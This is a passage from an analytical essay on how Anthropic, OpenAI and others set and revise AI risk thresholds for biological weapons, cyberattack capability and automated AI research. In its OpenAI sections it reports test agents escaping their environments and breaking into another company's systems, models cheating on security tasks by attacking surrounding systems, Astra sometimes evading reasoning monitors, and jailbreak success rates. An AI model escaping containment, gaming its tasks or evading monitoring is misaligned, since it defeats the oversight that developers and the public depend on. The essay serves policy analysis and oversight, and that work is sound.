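| Lower weapons threshold | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines and textbooks | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | The same people, but only for chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Higher weapons threshold | Left for later | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Replacing the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
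| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures or withdraw the model, and pause training of anything as capable | Delay promised only in some competitive situations |

The last row shows the most important change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

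At the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its own plans. It recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around, including much stronger protection for model weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

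Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a competitor that cannot make that argument.

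Neither promise depends on the weapons thresholds. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model by its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. A model that crossed only the higher weapons threshold would trigger extra safeguards but no promised delay.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The zone of ambiguity had left it with a weak case for action by governments and other companies. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report in which the highest of five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher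 safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Its central argument is that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people try to misuse Claude and its safeguards stop 90% of them, while a rival's safeguards stop only 50%. With Claude available, 100 people get help. If Anthropic withdraws Claude and more than 200 of the 1,000 switch to the rival, more than 100 get help. So withdrawal could easily backfire if the rival's model were equally good. But if Claude were much more capable, the 100 people who got past its safeguards might be a greater danger than several hundred using the weaker model.

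The argument is therefore stronger for a company in the middle of the pack than for the leader, which may be why Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023, but it rejected a version of it in a footnote to its first policy, saying that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. When Anthropic abandoned the unconditional promise, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

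In exchange, the company promised to disclose more. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders must review any report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from other developers, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve.

The August 2026 report disclosed that the biological classifiers had not been running on conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors were presumably less likely than the public to be planning an attack. Still, a large part of Anthropic's traffic lacked a safeguard that the company had adopted as a precaution, and outsiders could not have discovered this themselves.

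### A threshold revised just before a model approached it

The revision of 26 May 2026 attracted less attention than February's but bears more directly on biological weapons. In it, Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold, for novel weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses this threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main obstacle to developing such a weapon. It must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from design to use, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

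Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as past the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Under the 2025 wording, that last admission would have come very close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold, which was substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic would also have had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a much less clear judgement. Under the new wording, a model can give a well-resourced team a great deal of help without crossing the threshold if the team would still need its rare specialist.

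Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition covers only one way AI could make novel weapons easier to develop. A model might, for instance, speed up a programme that already has the specialists it needs. Anthropic could reply that almost any good scientific assistant substantially helps a team of scientists, so the old wording would eventually have covered every useful model, dangerous or not. Replacing a rare expert is more clear-cut and easier to link to an increase in the number of groups able to cause a disaster.

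The new threshold isn't easy to test, though. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model was also below it. That conclusion rests mostly on people's judgements that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of these evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one expert's change of mind could matter a good deal.

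### Learning or loosening

This history could mean that Anthropic wrote its first thresholds knowing little about dangerous models and has corrected them as it learned, or that it has moved a threshold whenever a model came near it.

The first reading fits the early changes well. Nobody could calculate a sixfold buffer, so keeping it would have protected no one. Anthropic had said from the start that it was "building the airplane while flying it", and the 2023 policy included a procedure for deciding that a test had been too cautious after it raised an alarm, and for rewriting it before training continued. In May 2025, when the lower threshold first mattered, the company applied the safeguards it had promised.

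But Anthropic dropped some promises shortly before they would have become burdensome. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped this in March 2025, explaining that thresholds don't naturally come in groups, and released its first model under ASL-3 two months later. Eight days before that release, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the time of the release, shows that the second reading was already circulating.

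If Anthropic were only learning, its changes should tighten its policy in some places and loosen it in others, and to some extent they do. It added a threshold for automated research in 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in 2025. In April 2026, it gave its oversight trust the power to demand outside reviews. But most of the additions concern what the company must study and publish, while most of the promises it removed concerned when it must stop. Better evidence about biology doesn't explain that difference. Anthropic mainly cites competition and politics to explain why it removed its commitment to pause.

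Anthropic was still willing to hold models back after it gave up the promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's latest steps as voluntary and still calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. The pause is strong evidence against the most cynical version of the second reading, because it costs Anthropic sales. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and because it gave up the promise in February, outsiders have no agreed condition for judging whether it ended the pause too soon.

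Anthropic would make future threshold revisions easier to trust if, after each one, it assessed the next model under both the old and the new wording and published both results. If the model is below both thresholds, the revision has not reduced safety. If it has crossed only the old one, as Claude Mythos 5 arguably had, the company would have to explain why the old limit was wrong when everyone could see which model benefited from the change.

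## OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold for cyberattack capability. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that its new model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the company released it two days after announcing the finding. Anthropic was similarly unsure when it tightened its safeguards over biological weapons, and it never settled whether its model had crossed a threshold.

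### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. The table gives the thresholds for cyberattacks, and a model reaches each one by meeting either of two conditions. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one deliberately strengthened against attack.

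| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits, without human help |
| Second condition | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |
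| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | The same, for a larger risk |

OpenAI's Critical threshold is about attacks that have no clear precedent, which defenders are least prepared for. A model at the High threshold mainly lets attackers do more of what they already do, with fewer skilled people.

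Both levels concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya attack caused far less damage, an estimated $10 billion. A model could therefore make ordinary cybercrime much worse without causing the kind of harm the framework is meant to prevent.

OpenAI gives no number for how much risk may remain after the safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the standard for High "super vague" and thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Sixteen months after publishing the Critical threshold, OpenAI had a model that might have crossed it.

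For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. But OpenAI can end the halt without convincing anyone outside the company, because it writes the standards, an internal group judges whether a model meets them, and its leadership makes the final decision.

### From High to Critical

Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that OpenAI's models went from scoring 27% on tests based on hacking competitions in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI warned that its models might reach the High threshold next. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, was still at that level.

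That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the agents once broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

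On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of testing and expert judgement. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra might have met.

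OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that much of its work on Astra was still on hold, as was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Monitoring was adding about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also expects staff to pause any activity that sets off one of the most serious alarms if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies the "cannot rule out" standard to a single alarm, which is reasonable because stopping one job for an hour causes little disruption.

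OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and released it on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

The threshold caused only some of the delays. The possible Critical rating led to the extra monitoring and the stricter requirements for Astra. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and a company with no thresholds might also have paused after that. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the possible rating when it explained why it had slowed down.

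Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and OpenAI's September announcement doesn't mention a new version. Smaller-scale work on new models continued in the meantime. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra until it had a complete standard for Critical models. OpenAI could answer that in August the rating was only a possibility, and that the framework requires it to specify the standard, not to publish it first. The wording allows both readings, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to settle the matter in advance.

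### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. But the benchmark was saturated, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That was still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

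Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits from them. This evidence did the most to confirm what had been only a possibility, because Astra had performed the dangerous task itself on real software. Testers can check directly whether an exploit works and report the flaw to the software's maker afterwards. Researchers can't test a biological threshold this way, so they have to use harmless substitutes and argue about what the results imply.

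However, the published evidence doesn't fully match the threshold's wording. One browser and one operating system are hardly "many" critical systems, although each may have a very large number of users. OpenAI based its decision on its evidence as a whole, some of which it may not have published.

An outside evaluation was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware:

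| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra failed most of the time on both Medium and Hard challenges, but did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for AI. An attacker's best result matters more than the average, so these failures matter less than they would for a security engineer. The rating seems justified on the first condition, if "many" is read generously. Public evidence for the second condition, a new kind of attack from start to finish, came only in December.

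### Restricted release

The public version of OpenAI's Astra reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A small group of testers, including the US government, got the full version first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. It also offered a billion dollars in credits, which expire after six months, to organisations that attackers might target, such as water suppliers, electricity grid operators and small local banks.

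These restrictions work only as well as the safeguards that enforce them. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI therefore has other defences, including classifiers, monitoring across conversations, and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

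OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something on its own. It gave models very hard security tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. One of OpenAI's main safeguards is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and when testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from such tests, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But OpenAI relies on monitoring for its most capable models, so it has reason to worry if each model is harder to monitor than the last.

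The precautions could also disrupt ordinary users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that false alarms could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### The British test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures attack capability differently. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model the goal of compromising them. Earlier tests mostly used puzzles from hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that those tests were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

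In early 2026, AISI was testing models on a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted 32-step route to the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the seven models tested, completing about 15.6 steps at about £65 an attempt, according to llm-wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the route. The table shows results from Mythos Preview onward, using figures from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

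| Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

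Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI designed it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so the models had to find one its designers did not know about. A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

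AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used the test. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. AISI regards the result as support for OpenAI's Critical rating, especially for the condition about new attacks from start to finish. AISI's support came three months after the release of the first Astra model.

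The tests left out several things that protect real companies. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. No security team was watching the network or responding to attacks. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, roughly the access of an attacker who had already got inside but had no passwords.

### A snapshot from March 2026

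In AISI's March results, the best model got about halfway through an attack on a weakly defended network and never finished. A model completed the attack the following month, and OpenAI released a model with Critical capability within six months. Someone judging only from the March results would naturally have concluded that AI couldn't yet carry out an attack on its own, so well-defended organisations had plenty of time.

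The trend in the same results was more worrying. The average number of steps that the best model completed had grown sixfold in 18 months, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the average would reach all 32 steps around September 2026. The first complete success would come earlier, because the average can reach 32 only if every attempt succeeds. Someone extrapolating in March would therefore have predicted successful attacks on this network during 2026. They could not have predicted how soon models would succeed against a much harder network, because AISI has no common scale for the two.

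Completing half the steps was also closer to finishing than it sounds. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 15.6 steps would succeed at about 95% of the steps it tried and finish one run in five. At 98.4% per step, it would finish six in ten. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, so the steps were evidently not equally hard, but raising per-step reliability by a few percentage points can still take a model from always failing to usually succeeding.

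### Whether the threshold gave enough time

The threshold gave OpenAI some warning. The first High model came six months before the company suspected that Astra was Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it had strengthened its safeguards with each release since February. Yet in August, after its agents had broken into another company, it was still working out the security requirements for its research systems.

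The warning also came rather late for a threshold meant to apply during development. On 2 August, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, so it was already using the model for serious work several days before it reached a conclusion about the model's hacking ability. Testing partly trained versions might have given an earlier warning. The framework allows for such tests when OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release.

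Everyone else had much less time. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. A hospital that had done nothing before the warning could hardly replace old equipment before Astra's release a week later. Because the threshold had not given such organisations enough time to prepare, the limits on access had to provide it.

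One company's threshold also could not cover attacks that use other models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes it largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This is closer to the danger that OpenAI's High threshold describes, an increase in familiar kinds of attack, than to Critical. Before these events, ailabwatch had argued that misuse of models behind a company's own service was relatively low-stakes, because the company would notice small incidents and could withdraw the model. That argument doesn't apply to open models, because nobody can withdraw them.

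### How far a test network resembles a defended one

The Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which is strong evidence that they can reliably beat Zero Energy. This is much weaker evidence about companies in general, because every run was on the same network. If that network has an unusual weakness, all the successes may depend on it. Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in, but also more to search through.

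The missing security team probably matters most. Real defenders can notice an intruder and cut off access, and stealth was one of the weak points METR found in AI agents. AISI's result can't show whether Astra would have escaped notice. It also doesn't show how well the models would do from outside the network, which AISI plans to test separately in the next version.

Even a good security team might not make attacks expensive, though. If defenders stopped 95% of attacks, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average for each success, which would cost about $3,400 in computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt. The total cost would be higher, because the attacker would also have to get inside 20 networks, avoid arrest and obtain a model without safeguards. But the computing cost would be small for a criminal who expects a $100,000 ransom.

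The test may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with better tools or more time. OpenAI's framework likewise treats any single test as a lower bound. The result is therefore good evidence that a dangerous capability exists, but it says little about how often attacks would succeed against a company that is actively defending itself.

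### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use these models too, and attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have found and fixed first. By November, software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports these figures from a speech by the head of the NCSC. AISI also spent two weeks checking its own cloud platform with frontier models, and found and fixed several real faults.

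Repairs may therefore make software safer in the long run. Companies that signed the August letter wrote of a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). They argued that AI can help fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. Attackers would then have fewer old flaws to find, however good their models became.

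However, a fix helps only the organisations that install it. In a hypothetical example, a company installs each fix 30 days after its release and attackers exploit the flaw after 25, so the company is exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the exposure grows to 25. Even if the company then halves its own delay to 15 days, it is exposed for ten, twice as long as before. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours and to connect less of their equipment to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

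Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Chismon argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something in a victim's network, but a hospital can't take the same risk when an agent reconfigures its systems. When Chismon made this argument in September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which supports Chismon's view but doesn't show which side has gained more overall.

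OpenAI is trying to give defenders a head start through tiered access. This will work best for the large security companies that join its programme, and worst for small organisations that have no one to apply. The head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model without the restrictions.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They consider the findings no immediate threat to the public.

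The government's announcements three days earlier had been harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in a notice it signed alone, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In another notice, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if attacks would be difficult now but serious later.

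A public hint came in the summer, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so someone considering only current capabilities in July would have treated the results as academic.

OpenAI's Critical threshold only partly covers the discovery of a mathematical weakness in a common cryptographic method. A practical attack using the weakness could affect many hardened systems at once, which fits the spirit of the definition. But the definition requires functional exploits or complete attacks, and a mathematical weakness is neither until somebody works out how to use it. The published tests behind Astra's rating involved finding flaws in software, which a maker can often repair in days, whereas replacing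 a cryptographic method means changing every system that relies on it. Among the thresholds discussed earlier, Karnofsky's tripwire for matching the best intelligence services is a closer fit, since codebreaking is part of those services' work.

The framework's safeguards, such as refusals and restricted access, are also designed to keep a dangerous ability away from users. But here the company's own researchers had the discovery, and the information was dangerous even if nobody ever released the model. OpenAI's thresholds contain no rule for deciding whom to tell about such a discovery, or how soon. The two companies decided in consultation with one government. To their credit, they found the weaknesses because they were testing for cryptographic ability, which the threshold did not specifically require.

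Slow responses are a problem for any capability threshold. Suppose replacing the affected cryptography takes three years and the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do. The safety margin would have to cover ten doublings, so the alert would have to come at about a thousandth of the dangerous level, when the models would look harmless. Nobody has measured the doubling time for cryptographic ability, but even if it were seven months, the alert would have to come at about 1/35 of that level.

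Fortunately, the US standards agency NIST already has standards for the replacement, post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. It rests on different mathematics, and the new findings do not affect it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They can move that quickly because cryptographers began preparing for quantum computers long before anyone had built one that could break the old methods.

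## Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Every safety margin and warning time so far is based on a fixed doubling time, which AI that speeds up AI research would shorten. Crossing the threshold for automated research therefore changes how fast models approach all the other thresholds, such as those for biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate takes months.

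The earlier warning-time example started from a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows the same example recalculated for two kinds of acceleration.

| Threshold | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Pace doubles after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month's work) | 9.5 months | 8.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year's work) | 22 months | 17 months | 14 months |

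Acceleration hardly changes when models reach the near threshold, but they reach the distant one much sooner. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare for the 2,000-hour threshold and therefore plans to start in about ten months. If the pace of progress doubles at month six, models cross the threshold four months into the work, eight months before it is finished.

The effect on safety margins is even larger, because halving the doubling time squares the margin a developer needs. A developer that tests every six months and has its safeguards ready would need a margin of 10 times instead of 3.2. If the safeguards took a year to build, the margin would rise from 32 times to about 1,000. A company that crosses the research threshold should therefore lower its alert thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks too, unless it has reason to think those abilities won't speed up. It may have such a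 reason for biology, since novices' success in the lab may not rise as fast as benchmark scores.

As with the cryptographic discoveries, refusals and restricted access do little here, because the people who use AI to speed up research are the developer's own staff, who can use a model even if it isn't released.

### Work replaced or pace gained

Companies define this threshold by the work that AI can take over and by the resulting pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) restates the conditions in Anthropic's current policy. The table compares them with those in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

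| Threshold | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Pace |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Work |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Either |
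| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automating the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost | Work |

Cotra gives a rough way to convert one unit into the other. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power each year and partly because they find better methods. If better methods normally supply half to two-thirds of the yearly gain, doubling that gain through methods alone means finding them 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of this speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra arrives at four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research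 goes faster.

The same arithmetic, without the last adjustment, converts OpenAI's thresholds to Anthropic's scale. An assistant that doubles each researcher's labour would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, well short of Anthropic's factor of two. Making progress five times as fast would take 49 to 81 times the labour. So if the two companies mean similar things by progress, OpenAI's Critical threshold is far higher than Anthropic's.

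Testers can check whether a model has reached a threshold based on work by giving it the work. But a company that watches only for full automation can miss a large acceleration. METR (2026) made this criticism in May, in a review of the case Anthropic had presented in February. By autumn the criticism looked well founded. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, yet Anthropic's progress had apparently doubled in speed.

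### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had invited METR to investigate that speed. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, staffing and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR didn't ask to try those models and didn't get the chance to.

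*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

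The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they have gained about 29 points a year, according to a chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted about equally well. Including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

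Overall, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. All of this concerns well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer, and METR says the link to broader abilities is uncertain.

If Anthropic moved at twice the old pace, it made two years of progress in one year, whereas at 1.1 times the old pace it gained about five extra weeks of progress. The published data make the low figure look unlikely but do not rule it out, so much of the confidence in "about twice" must come from evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

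### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

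Anthropic's employees disagreed. According to Brinsa, one said that some ideas once went untested because each took a day or two to program, and that the team now tries far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a subtler objection. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. This R&D compute is different from the computing power that goes into training a finished model, which METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

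software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI quadrupled research labour and Anthropic also quadrupled its R&D compute, progress would be four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour would account for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, and any new employees would account for part of labour's share. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration was below half.

This dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the purchase. But the distinction matters for policy, because a government could limit R&D compute much more easily than how researchers use AI.

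It also affects whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold. On Cotra's reading, METR's findings show that it had. A stricter reader would object that AI contributed a factor of only 1.7. The baseline can also be challenged. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's comparison period may have included an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. The question is less pressing because Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, but a different company with the same numbers could have defended the opposite conclusion.

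### What outsiders cannot check

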